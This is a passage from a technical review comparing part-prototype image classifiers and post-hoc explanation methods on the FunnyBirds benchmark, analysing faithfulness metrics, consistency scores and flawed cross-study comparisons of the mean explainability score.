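Comparisons between rows are less reliable. ProtoPNet's similarity drops steeply as soon as the match stops being perfect, but ProtoTree uses $e^{-d^2}$, which hardly changes at small distances. The same disturbance to the features can therefore reduce similarity much more in ProtoPNet than in ProtoTree. This may also partly explain why ProtoPNet's training photographs lose so much more similarity than its test photographs. After projection, a prototype matches its own training photograph exactly, so any disturbance starts from the steepest part of the curve.

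In the random baseline, blackening up to 2% of a car photograph's pixels reduces a ProtoPNet prototype's similarity to an average of 60% of its original value. Randomly chosen pixels are unlikely to contain that much of the evidence for the match, so the blackening itself probably causes much of the drop.

Even so, the experiment gives some support to the idea that prototypes are local. When Xu-Darme and colleagues progressively deleted pixels in the order given by PRP, ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50 lost over 80% of their similarity on average before the deleted area reached 2% of the training photograph, or about 1,000 pixels. With VGG19, and in ProtoTree, the same loss required deleting around 7%. A prototype's receptive field can cover the entire image, as Carmichael and colleagues point out, but the match may still depend on a small area. The deletion results don't show whether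 it also needs the rest of the image.

Better displays also change what a classifier appears to look at. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped with the bird. For the same ProtoTree network and photographs, 51.9% of the test patches were irrelevant with ProtoTree's own display and 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the share fell much less, from 8.8% to 8.0% with ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 16.6% with VGG19.

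A patch that overlaps the bird is plausible, but the overlap doesn't show that the prototype responds to that patch. PRP is more trustworthy because deleting the pixels it highlights changes the similarity more. These results suggest that inaccurate boxes could explain some of the 26.3% of FunnyBirds patches that touched no part, but the changes for ProtoPNet are too small to suggest that they explain most of them. Applying PRP to the FunnyBirds network and repeating the patch check would test this directly.

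### Prototypes that mix several parts

Even when a prototype's patch is correctly placed, a user may be unsure what the prototype represents if the patch marks a wing in one image and a foot in the next. *Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, a method for splitting such mixed prototypes. YoursProtoP builds on PIP-Net, a part-prototype classifier whose classes share prototypes. PIP-Net applies a softmax across the prototypes at every grid location, so a stronger response from one means a weaker response from the others.

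On FunnyBirds, the study measures mixing with pattern purity. The researchers take the ten patches in which a prototype responds most strongly and use the masks to list the parts in each. If $k$ is the number of different combinations of parts among the ten patches, then

$$PP=\frac{1}{k}$$

If six of a prototype's ten patches show a wing and a foot and the other four show only a foot, the prototype has two combinations and a purity of 0.5. If all ten showed both parts, its purity would be 1, so a perfect score does not mean that a prototype represents a single part. The formula also ignores how common each combination is. A prototype with nine patches showing a foot and one showing a tail still scores 0.5, although most people would probably call it a foot detector.

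The method splits a prototype in three steps:

1. It copies the prototype, including its weights for the classes.
2. It sorts the prototype's patches into two groups, one for each concept, and adds a reference group of patches on which other prototypes respond strongly. For FunnyBirds, the masks determine the two groups. For photographs, a clustering procedure or a user does.
3. It trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, and lowers the response of both on the reference group. The rest of the network stays fixed.

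The researchers then give the two prototypes new random class weights and train those weights for one pass through the data. They split a prototype only if at least two of its combinations each occur in two or more patches, so they don't split the foot detector with one stray tail.

In their FunnyBirds example, one prototype responded both to a red wing with a leg and to a leg alone, and they split it into two, one for each pattern. Across five trained networks, purity rose as they split more prototypes, with the largest gains from the first splits, but classification accuracy fell. They measured the rise in purity only on the prototypes they split, and some of it follows from the design, because they used the same masks to sort the patches and to score the result.

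On photographs of birds, accuracy stayed at 84.3% after ten prototypes were split. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, but purity here is a different measure, the share of a prototype's patches that contain its most frequent part. The study claims to make prototypes consistent without reducing accuracy, which matches the results on the bird photographs but not those from the longer series of splits on FunnyBirds.

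In a user study, 18 participants rated the split bird prototypes as more consistent than the originals in 88.3% of their judgements. Like pattern purity, these judgements describe the displayed patches, not what the prototype depends on. The prototype for a red wing with a leg could still respond to the leg alone and just happen to score highest on images with a red wing nearby. Rendering those birds without the wing would show whether the split changed what the prototype responds to or only which images it displays.

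## How later prototype classifiers scored on the same dataset

The FunnyBirds scores of ProtoPNet's successors let readers compare how consistently prototypes mark the same part and how well they show what separates one species from another. A prototype that marks the wing in every image is easier for a user to follow than one that marks the wing in one and a foot in the next, but it may still not show how species differ. Most of the scores come from *Tell me why*, in which Turbé and colleagues tested four classifiers, including one of their own.

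### Four classifiers in one study

PIP-Net, the classifier that YoursProtoP modifies, shares its prototypes between classes and links each class to a few of them with non-negative weights. Before it learns the classes, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image to match a patch to the same prototype in both.

ST-ProtoPNet keeps most of ProtoPNet's design but gives each class two groups of prototypes. "Support" prototypes lie close to the boundary with other classes, where classes are hardest to tell apart, and "trivial" prototypes lie far from it.

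ProtoViT uses a vision transformer as its base network. Each prototype consists of several small patches that can match separate but nearby places in the test image, so a prototype can still fit a wing when the bird's pose changes.

ProtoFM, proposed by Turbé and colleagues, leaves a large pretrained vision transformer (DINOv2) unchanged and trains only a small module of about a million parameters on top of it. The module assigns every image patch to prototypes that all classes share. Training encourages it to use few prototypes and to assign patches with similar DINOv2 features to the same one. ProtoFM has no projection step, so a prototype is not identical to any one training patch, and users see the patches closest to it instead.

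| | PIP-Net | ST-ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | ProtoFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CSDC | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| PC | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| DC | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| SD | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| TS | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Prototypes per prediction | 2 | 20 | 504 | 6 |

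ProtoViT does well on CSDC, PC and DC, but its D of 0.40 means it also marks as important 60% of what is unimportant to the network. ProtoFM does well on all four metrics.

ST-ProtoPNet classifies almost every bird correctly, but its SD is within the range that random importances would produce. Its two groups of prototypes may not be the cause, since ProtoPNet's SD fell from 0.73 to about 0.5 when Opłatek and colleagues changed its base network from ResNet-50 to VGG19 or DenseNet169.

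Turbé and colleagues changed the part importances as well. Let $h_j$ be the overall activation of prototype $j$, $w_{kj}$ its weight for class $k$, and $A_j(u)$ how strongly location $u$ is assigned to it. The importance of that location for the class is

$$PI_k(u)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j\,\frac{A_j(u)}{\sum_{u'}A_j(u')}$$

Each prototype's contribution to the logit is a fixed number of points, divided among the parts according to its assignment. If a prototype contributes 4 points, with 80% of its assignment on the beak and 20% on the wings, the beak gets 3.2 points and the wings get 0.8. The total would still be 4 if the prototype's map covered twice the area. This avoids the fault of filled boxes, which give more importance to prototypes with larger boxes.

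The formula assumes that the features at a location describe that location, which a transformer does not guarantee. Still, ProtoFM's TS of 0.99 is good evidence that its maps are accurate enough to tell classes apart, at least on these birds.

### Showing the same part every time

The consistency measure asks whether a prototype lands on the same part in different images of a class. Turbé and colleagues adapted it from Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. The calculation has three steps:

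1. For each image, multiply the prototype's assignment map by the prototype's importance for the class. The prototype touches a part if the result exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's mask.
2. For each of the five parts, calculate the share of the class's images in which the prototype touches it.
3. Count the prototype as consistent if the share for at least one part reaches a threshold, which is 80% in the original measure.

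The score is the proportion of consistent prototypes among those that take part in a class's predictions, averaged over the classes.

The measure is lenient, because a prototype that touches all five parts in every image counts as perfectly consistent even though nobody could say which part it stands for. It also ignores changes in which other parts appear with the main one. *Personalized Interpretability* uses a stricter definition, under which a FunnyBirds prototype is inconsistent if at least two different combinations of parts each occur in a minimum number of its patches. A prototype that marked a wing and a foot in half of the images and only a foot in the rest would be inconsistent by that definition but consistent by the rule above, because the foot is always there. PIP-Net's score of 1.00 therefore does not rule out prototypes that mix parts in this way.

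High consistency may also depend on how finely a classifier divides the image. PIP-Net usually uses a 28 × 28 grid. With that grid, Janusz and colleagues report a purity of 0.93 on test photographs of birds, meaning that on average 93% of a prototype's ten strongest patches show the same part. With a standard 7 × 7 grid and less training of the base network, purity fell to 0.34, below ProtoPNet's 0.46.

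A prototype can be consistent without distinguishing between all the classes. FunnyBirds have only four kinds of feet, so each kind belongs to about 12 of the 50 classes. A prototype that marked the same feet in every image would get a perfect consistency score, but it could not explain why the classifier chose one of those 12 classes over the others. Conversely, a prototype can fail the consistency test even though every patch it marks helps to identify the class. This would happen if a class had a distinctive tail and distinctive wings, and the prototype marked the tail in half of the images and the wings in the rest.

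PIP-Net scored 1.00 for consistency and 0.00 for TS, while ProtoViT scored 0.00 and 0.92. Both zeros may partly reflect how the scores work, so ProtoFM is a more reliable example of the two cases. Turbé and colleagues retrained it several times, each time leaving out one term of its training objective. Without the term that groups patches by their DINOv2 features, consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.37, but the summary score mX only fell from 0.92 to 0.90. Without the term that governs how patches are assigned to prototypes, consistency was 0.41 and mX was again 0.90. The six FunnyBirds protocols would have shown little sign that many of the prototypes had stopped marking a regular part.

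### ProtoViT's consistency of zero

Turbé and colleagues say that individual ProtoViT prototypes often land on different parts of the bird. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), which introduced ProtoViT, claims instead that its prototypes have consistent meanings with three different base networks. The paper supports this with example images. In its user study, ten participants with some knowledge of machine learning saw ten bird photographs, each with the three most similar prototypes from ProtoViT, ProtoPNet and another successor of ProtoPNet. The paper reports that ProtoViT did better than the other two on clarity of reasoning and coherence of the prototypes.

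The disagreement may arise because the participants saw only three prototypes per image, while the consistency score covers every prototype with some importance for the prediction, an average of 504 for ProtoViT. With so many prototypes, the importance cut-off of 0.1 is hard to reach. If the importances are shares of the class score, they average 0.002, and at most nine can exceed 0.1. Step 1 treats the remaining prototypes as touching no part, so they count as inconsistent wherever their maps lie.

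ProtoViT's stability score of 0.98 fits this explanation. Stability measures whether a prototype touches the same parts after a small disturbance to the image, so a prototype that touches nothing before or after is perfectly stable. The score doesn't prove the explanation, because a stable prototype could also touch different parts in different images. Replacing the fixed cut-off with a fraction of each prototype's own maximum would show how much of the zero comes from the cut-off rather than from ProtoViT's prototypes.

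### PIP-Net's target sensitivity of zero

The most likely cause of PIP-Net's TS of zero is the rule that counts a tie as a failure. An uninformative explanation should score about 0.5. Even if only ten images were usable, the chance of all 20 comparisons failing at even odds would be about one in a million, so something must have made them fail systematically. Turbé and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign that PIP-Net's prototypes often fail to highlight the features the network used.

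PIP-Net easily produces ties because it uses so few prototypes. TS uses explanations for two classes that the bird does not belong to. If the two or so prototypes for each class match nothing in the image, every part has an importance of zero in both explanations, and neither comparison succeeds.

Hesse and colleagues use an image only if removing each class's own pair of shared parts lowers that class's logit more than removing the other pair does. PIP-Net computes each logit as a sum of prototype responses with non-negative weights. If none of a class's prototypes responds, removing a part cannot lower that class's logit, so the test should normally exclude the image.

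This leaves several ways to arrive at exactly zero:

- The prototypes respond very weakly. Any difference between the drops is enough for an image to stay in the test, but an explanation that leaves out weak responses would still be blank.
- No image stays in the test, and the code reports the average over no images as zero.
- The code produces the same map whichever class it is asked about, for instance because it always explains the predicted class.

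The second seems the least likely. If each class relied on two single-part prototypes, spread evenly over the five parts, at least one of class A's prototypes would respond to a shared part in 70% of cases, as would at least one of class B's. About half of the images would then stay in the test.

Alternatively, PIP-Net's maps may really favour the wrong parts in every image, but that would be strange for a network with 99% accuracy whose prototypes mark parts so regularly. All of this is inferred from the formula. Counting the usable images and the ties in the evaluation code would settle the question.

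PIP-Net's other scores are better evidence against its explanations. CSDC, PC and DC are low mainly because the explanations mark so little. An explanation that marked only the tail would have a PC of about 0.18, since about five other classes share each tail, and PIP-Net's PC is 0.22. Marking few parts does not force SD down nearly as far, however. If an explanation gives all its importance to one part, and the five logit drops are all different, the bird's SD depends only on the true rank of that part:

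| True rank of the highlighted part | SD for the bird |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.15 |

PIP-Net's average of 0.58 lies between ranks 2 and 3. So if its explanations highlight about one part per bird, that part is only slightly more important to the network than one picked at random. Turbé and colleagues may well be right about PIP-Net, but SD supports their conclusion better than TS does.

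### How much of the score a display covers

The number of prototypes per prediction affects whether anyone can use the explanation. A PIP-Net user has two matches to check, and a ProtoFM user has six. If a prediction uses 504 prototypes, nobody will check them all, so the software has to show only some of them.

Published counts can hide this problem. On bird photographs, Turbé and colleagues report ten prototypes per prediction for both ProtoPNet and ProtoViT, the number that belongs to each class. On FunnyBirds, they count every prototype with non-zero importance, including those of other classes, and ProtoViT's count rises to 504. Many of the 504 may have a negligible effect, but the count does not show which ones.

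Turbé and colleagues note that most displays include three or four prototypes, which often account for less than half of the prediction. They propose printing the share that is covered next to every explanation and call it the score explained by composition (SEC). For a set $S$ of displayed prototypes, it amounts to

$$SEC=\frac{\sum_{j\in S} w_{kj}h_j}{\sum_{j} w_{kj}h_j}$$

If the three displayed prototypes contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a class score of 10, SEC is 60%. This share is easiest to interpret when no contribution is negative. If the displayed prototypes contributed 12 and the hidden ones −2, SEC would be 120%, and the user would not learn that some evidence counted against the class.

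Another limitation of SEC is that it measures how much of the score the displayed prototypes account for, not whether they are enough for the decision. Janusz and colleagues tested something closer to that with ProtoQuant on bird photographs, keeping only the highest-weighted prototypes of each class and setting the other weights to zero. Accuracy fell from 87.8% with all 3,000 prototypes to 67.2% with ten per class and 56.1% with five. A user who saw only the top ten would be missing evidence that the classifier needs for about a fifth of the images. After further training with the reduced set, accuracy with ten per class was 86.1%, so a classifier trained with that limit can give short explanations with little loss of accuracy. With one prototype per class, accuracy was only 42.0% even after further training.

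### SIC compares whole images

SIC, the classifier by Wolf and colleagues, avoids long lists of prototypes by storing three training images per class. A network turns each stored image into one feature vector for the whole picture, not a grid of them, and does the same with the test image. If $v_{k,i}$ are the stored vectors of class $k$ and $v$ is the vector of the test image, the logit is

$$z_k=b+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(v,v_{k,i})}{T}$$

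where $b$ and $T$ are constants. After each pass through the training data, Wolf and colleagues group the vectors of a class into clusters and store the real image nearest to the centre of each cluster.

The network is a B-cos network, so its entire computation for one image $x$ is equivalent to multiplying $x$ by a single matrix, $f(x)=W(x)\,x$. The logit is therefore exactly the sum of contributions from individual pixels, plus the constant $b$. Wolf and colleagues score the resulting heat map on FunnyBirds, so the scores do not measure whether the three stored images help a user.

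SIC scores 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for SD and 0.95 for TS, compared with 0.89, 0.69 and 0.89 for an ordinary B-cos network without stored images. The 0.03 gap in SD is no larger than the change Hesse and colleagues saw when they retrained the same network. SIC's D is 0.97, the highest of any classifier in this section, which means its explanations rarely mark a part the network ignores.

SIC has an SD of 0.72, although its pixel contributions add up exactly to the logit. Wolf and colleagues prove that the contributions satisfy six formal requirements, and on that basis call the explanations faithful. But the proofs treat the matrix $W(x)$ as fixed for a given image, and the matrix changes when a part is removed. Suppose the tail contributes 6 points to a logit of 10 and the wings contribute 4. If the wings contribute 8 once the tail is gone, removing the tail lowers the logit by 2 instead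 of 6. The SD is therefore compatible with the proofs, and it shows that meeting the formal requirements does not guarantee that the contributions will match the effect of removing a part.

### Two definitions of the mean explainability score

Turbé and colleagues report an mX of 0.92 for ProtoFM and write that it beats all 24 combinations of network and explanation method from the 2023 study. The highest-scoring of those 24 used BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results.

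The comparison does not hold, because mX has two definitions. Hesse and colleagues average completeness, SD and TS. The values that Turbé and colleagues print for their four classifiers match an average that also includes accuracy and background independence:

$$mX_5=\frac{A+BI+Com+SD+TS}{5}$$

The table gives both averages, calculated from the rounded scores. The SIC and BagNet rows use the scores that Wolf and colleagues list, and the ProtoPNet row uses the boxes with the repaired code.

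| Classifier | Completeness | SD | TS | mX (three scores) | mX (five scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| SIC | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

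BagNet scores slightly higher than ProtoFM under both definitions of mX. ProtoFM comes out ahead only if its five-score average is compared with BagNet's three-score average, which is probably what happened. The like-for-like differences, 0.01 and 0.02, are smaller than the changes in mX that Hesse and colleagues saw after retraining, so ProtoFM, SIC and BagNet are best described as level.

This is still a good result for a part-prototype classifier. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, Wolf and colleagues measured 62% accuracy for BagNet, which can only use evidence that fits inside a small patch, and 83% for SIC. Turbé and colleagues tested ProtoFM on other photographs, and it classified 86% of the 200 bird species correctly.

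The five-score version also makes weak explanations look better. It includes accuracy and background independence, which are properties of the network rather than of its explanations and are close to 1 for nearly every network in these studies. With them included, random importances for a perfect classifier would score about 0.70 instead of 0.50. PIP-Net's 0.64 is below that 0.70, and ST-ProtoPNet's 0.77 is not far above it.

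### ProtoQuant and the uncorrected baseline

ProtoQuant also leaves its base network unchanged. Janusz and colleagues first learn a codebook, a fixed list of feature vectors that serve as prototypes. They do this without class labels, by moving each vector towards the image features closest to it. They then compare every image location with every prototype, apply a softmax across the prototypes as PIP-Net does, keep each prototype's highest value, and learn non-negative weights from prototypes to classes.

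On FunnyBirds, they report overall scores of 0.73 for ProtoQuant, 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet, and conclude that ProtoQuant is the best of the three. For ProtoPNet, they use the three-score mX from before the code repair, although two of them had worked on the paper whose erratum replaced the scores used to calculate it.

With the repaired code, ProtoPNet has an mX of 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with summed similarity maps. ProtoQuant's lead of 0.25 shrinks to 0.04 with boxes and disappears with summed maps, and InfoDisent is no longer ahead with either. If ProtoQuant's score is a five-score average, the comparison is even less favourable to it, since ProtoPNet's corrected five-score average is 0.80.

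ProtoQuant may still have advantages that the overall score does not capture, including the stability under changes outside the highlighted region that Janusz and colleagues measured on photographs. Unlike the other classifiers, it could also be compared with Grad-CAM on identical features, so any difference in their scores would not come from the base network. This is possible because Janusz and colleagues built the FunnyBirds version of ProtoQuant on the ResNet-50 and vision transformer that Hesse and colleagues had already trained, the same kinds of network on which the 2023 study tested its post-hoc methods.

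### Comparing scores across studies

These studies used different base networks, training runs and rules for part importance, so small gaps between their results mean little, but some of the gaps in TS are large enough to matter. ProtoViT, ProtoFM and SIC score between 0.92 and 0.99, while ProtoPNet scores 0.56 with boxes and 0.64 with summed maps. That gap is much larger than the changes in TS from retraining, which reached 0.07 in the 2023 study, or from switching ProtoPNet's display, which was 0.08. The new importance formula cannot account for the whole gap, because ST-ProtoPNet scored only 0.64 in the same study as ProtoViT and ProtoFM. The best later classifiers are better than ProtoPNet at showing what distinguishes one class from another.

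ProtoFM and SIC also mark far fewer unimportant parts than ProtoPNet, with D scores of 0.92 and 0.97 compared with about 0.6. The rule for choosing parts could matter more here, but ProtoPNet's D barely rose when Opłatek and colleagues replaced the boxes with summed maps, so changing the display alone is unlikely to close the gap. ProtoViT has a high TS but a D of 0.40, so a classifier can score well on TS without giving selective explanations.

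On SD, by contrast, none of the later part-prototype classifiers with a published score ranks the parts clearly better than the corrected ProtoPNet. ProtoViT matches ProtoPNet's score with boxes, ProtoFM and SIC score 0.03 lower, and all three are below the 0.83 that ProtoPNet reaches with summed maps. While papers used the old ProtoPNet figure of 0.24, ranking seemed to be where the field had improved most. The corrected figure comes from a single network, so it is too early to say that the newer classifiers are worse, but there is no evidence of progress.

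It is also unclear how much of the improvement in TS comes from the prototypes. ProtoFM starts from DINOv2 features, ProtoViT from another vision transformer, and SIC from a B-cos network. The B-cos network has a TS of 0.89 even without any stored images. Training ProtoPNet's prototype layer on frozen DINOv2 features and scoring it with the formula used for ProtoFM would separate the effect of the base network from that of the newer designs.

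## How post-hoc explanation methods scored on the same dataset

ProtoPNet was meant to give explanations closer to the network's real reasoning than those of post-hoc methods. Opłatek and colleagues write that this advantage was long "strictly theoretical" because nobody had tested it systematically. Hesse and colleagues made the comparison possible in their 2023 study. They scored six post-hoc methods, one of them a variant of another, on each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). They also scored two methods made for transformers and four networks that produce their own explanations, including ProtoPNet.

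### How each method assigns importance

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a blank image $b$ to the real image $x$. Pixel $i$ receives

$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the values of all pixels add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. Input×Gradient takes only the gradient at the real image and multiplies it by the pixel value. This is much faster, but it fails when the network's response has levelled off. If a redder wing would no longer raise the logit, the gradient there is zero and the wing gets no importance, even though the logit depends on it.

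The other methods work as follows:

- Grad-CAM weights the last feature grid by gradients and enlarges the result.
- RISE hides random regions of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high.
- LIME also hides regions, but fits a simple linear model to the outputs.
- Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive transformer layers to estimate how much each image patch feeds into the output. Its map is the same for every class.
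- Chefer LRP starts from the score of one class and passes it back through the transformer layer by layer, so its map does depend on the class.

BagNet and B-cos networks build the explanation into the model. BagNet scores each patch of 33 × 33 pixels separately and combines the results, so the map of patch scores is both the explanation and the computation. A B-cos network changes the basic multiplication inside each layer. As Wolf and colleagues describe it, an input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ give

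$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x,w))$$

With $B=2$, an input at an angle of 60° to the weights produces an output equal to a quarter of the input's length, compared with half in an ordinary layer with weights of length 1. The network therefore learns weights that line up with the features it relies on, which makes the single matrix that summarises its computation for an image easier to interpret.

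### The network matters as much as the method

The table gives SD, TS and mX, in that order. A dash marks a score that the method cannot produce.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.98 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.91 / 0.82 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.67 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.66 |
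| RISE | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.77 |
| LIME | – / – / 0.30 | – / – / 0.29 | – / – / 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | | | 0.76 / – / 0.52 |
| Chefer LRP | | | 0.74 / 0.95 / 0.86 |

Integrated Gradients is the most dependable of the methods that work on all three networks. Grad-CAM ranks the parts well on VGG16, with an SD of 0.75, but its SD of 0.55 on ResNet-50 is barely better than guessing. On the vision transformer, it ranks the parts fairly well but cannot distinguish between two classes. A claim about Grad-CAM's faithfulness therefore means little without the name of the network.

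All the post-hoc methods with an SD score do worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, and on ResNet-50 they all score between 0.53 and 0.59. Methods this different are unlikely to score so similarly by chance. The five logit drops may be so close together in this network that their order is partly noise, which no method could reproduce. The spread of the drops would show whether this is the cause, but the published scores don't include it.

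RISE on the vision transformer has the highest SD in the study, 0.79. It is also one of the methods closest in procedure to the test, since it hides regions of the image and measures the effect on the score. (An explanation consisting of the five logit drops would get an SD of 1 by definition.) But RISE scores only 0.56 on ResNet-50, so a similar procedure doesn't guarantee a high SD. Hesse and colleagues estimate that running RISE on 2,500 images would take about 50 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

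Taking the absolute value of Integrated Gradients, so that evidence for and against a class counts the same, slightly raises completeness on every network but lowers TS by 0.08 to 0.17. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the negative values matter for identifying regions that do not belong to the class.

LIME's mX is about 0.3 because its two undefined scores are counted as zero. Its completeness, 0.86 to 0.91, is about the same as that of Integrated Gradients. Attention rollout's undefined TS is also counted as zero. With a TS of 0.5, the score expected from guessing, its mX would be 0.69 instead of 0.52. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so it cannot show why the network chose one class over another. The zero reflects this limitation, but it also places rollout below methods that give misleading answers.

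### Are built-in explanations more faithful?

The usual argument for built-in explanations is that post-hoc methods only estimate what each input contributed. Wolf and colleagues add that these estimates introduce errors when the input has as many dimensions as an image. The next table compares the networks that have built-in explanations with two post-hoc methods applied to ResNet-50. ProtoPNet's scores come from the repaired code.

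| Explanation | Completeness | SD | TS | mX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet, boxes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, summed maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

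ProtoPNet's SD of 0.75 ties with Grad-CAM on VGG16 for fourth place among the 21 explanations with an SD score, behind BagNet and behind RISE and rollout on the vision transformer. It ranks first with summed maps. But its TS of 0.56 is the second lowest of the 20 available, above only Grad-CAM on the vision transformer. Although ProtoPNet's explanations rank the parts about as well as any, they give little information about why the bird belongs to one class and not another.

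On SD, ProtoPNet's boxes score 0.16 higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the same type of base network. That gap is about five times the largest change that Hesse and colleagues saw after retraining. The lead may not come from the built-in explanations, because the two scores describe different networks. ProtoPNet has its own output layer and training objective, which may have produced a network whose logit drops are further apart and easier to rank. Running Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on the trained ProtoPNet would test this, but the 2023 study didn't do so. If they also scored 0.75, the prototypes would have no advantage in ranking.

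The lead may not hold for other base networks. In the reimplementation by Opłatek and colleagues, ProtoPNet with VGG19 had an SD of 0.48, far below the 0.75 that Grad-CAM reached on the similar VGG16.

The mX of B-cos is only about 0.01 higher than that of Integrated Gradients, although Hesse and colleagues write that B-cos outperforms competing methods on the same base network. B-cos ranks the parts better (0.69 against 0.59) but separates the classes less well (0.89 against 0.98). It is also the only network in the study that reacts much to the background, with a background independence of 0.87.

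X-DNN falls between the two families. It is an ordinary network without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. Without them, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the logit, so the gradient is the same all the way from the blank image to the real one, and Integrated Gradients reduces to Input×Gradient. Input×Gradient has an mX of 0.64 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.79 on X-DNN, a larger gain than switching to most other methods would have given.

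The results don't support a general claim that built-in explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones. BagNet has the highest mX, but Chefer LRP and Grad-CAM on VGG16, both at 0.86, score higher than the B-cos network, and ProtoPNet with boxes ties with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. Faithfulness seems to depend on how much of the computation the explanation covers. In BagNet, a patch score cannot depend on anything outside the patch. B-cos contributions are exact from pixels to logit, although any pixel may influence the weight of any other. ProtoPNet's explanation is exact only from the similarity scores onwards.

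### Why BagNet's ranking isn't perfect

BagNet's SD is only 0.76, even though its logit is an average of patch scores, which is about as close as a real network gets to the additive model SD is based on.

Removing a part reveals whatever is behind it, and the patches there can still contribute to the logit. Suppose the patches on the tail contribute 6 points and those on the wings contribute 5. With the tail removed, its patches show body and background and contribute 3, while with the wings removed, their patches contribute nothing. The map ranks the tail first because it describes only the complete bird, but removing the tail lowers the logit by 3 and removing the wings lowers it by 5.

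In this case, the map correctly shows where the score came from, while SD is based on how much the score would fall if a part were removed. The two match only if every removed part leaves behind an equally uninformative view. An SD below 1 is therefore not always an error by the explanation method, and we don't know the highest SD a method could achieve without using the edited images.

### Swapping features between two birds

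Hesse and colleagues also tested counterfactual visual explanations (CVE), a post-hoc method that shows what would have to change for the network to pick another class, instead of producing importances. CVE takes an image of the predicted class and one of the other class. It looks for locations where swapping their features moves the prediction furthest towards the other class, and shows the user the matching patches.

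A swap makes sense to a person if it exchanges a beak for a beak, but not if it exchanges an eye for a neck. The researchers used the part masks to count the swaps in which the two patches did not touch the same part. The table gives the average number of these swaps per pair of birds for VGG16.

| The birds differ in | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 1.65 | 1.30 |
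| Several parts | 2.75 | 2.62 |

In the aligned pairs with several differences, the birds differed in 4.07 parts on average. Hesse and colleagues conclude that many of the proposed swaps are semantically incorrect. The pairs that differ in one part are the clearest evidence, because replacing that part would turn one bird into the other, yet CVE still proposed more than one mismatched swap on average. They don't report the total number of swaps, so it is harder to judge how bad the method is overall. An average of 1.65 mismatches would be poor if CVE proposed two swaps but tolerable if it proposed ten. Birds with more differences also require more swaps, so the higher numbers in the second row may not mean a higher error rate. Changing the viewpoint did not make the results worse, although one might expect it to.

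This tests plausibility. The swaps are faithful in a narrow sense, because CVE selects them for changing the network's output. The problem is again in mapping features back to pixels. A feature on the neck may carry information about the beak next to it, so swapping it may be a reasonable edit inside the network even though the two displayed patches have nothing in common.

An experimenter could use the renderer to test faithfulness directly. They could replace the first bird's tail, wings and other differing parts with the second bird's, one at a time, and record which swap changes the logits most. If CVE is faithful, it should highlight that part. Each swap leaves a complete bird, so the result doesn't depend on how the network responds to a missing part.

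### From rendered birds to photographs

Researchers can't re-render a photograph of a bird without its beak. When presenting the 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues call evaluating explanation methods a chicken-and-egg problem, because we need to know how a network works to evaluate the methods we use to find that out.

The ImageNet benchmark by Hesse and colleagues is the nearest equivalent to SD for photographs. They first train the model further on images with a missing patch. They then divide each image into 16 square patches, replace one patch at a time with a uniform colour, and compare the logit drops with the attribution inside each patch. They report the plain rank correlation $r$, which can be converted to the SD scale using $(1+r)/2$. The last column of the table shows incremental deletion, an older and more common test that deletes more and more of the photograph in order of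 importance. Its scores are on a separate scale, and higher is better.

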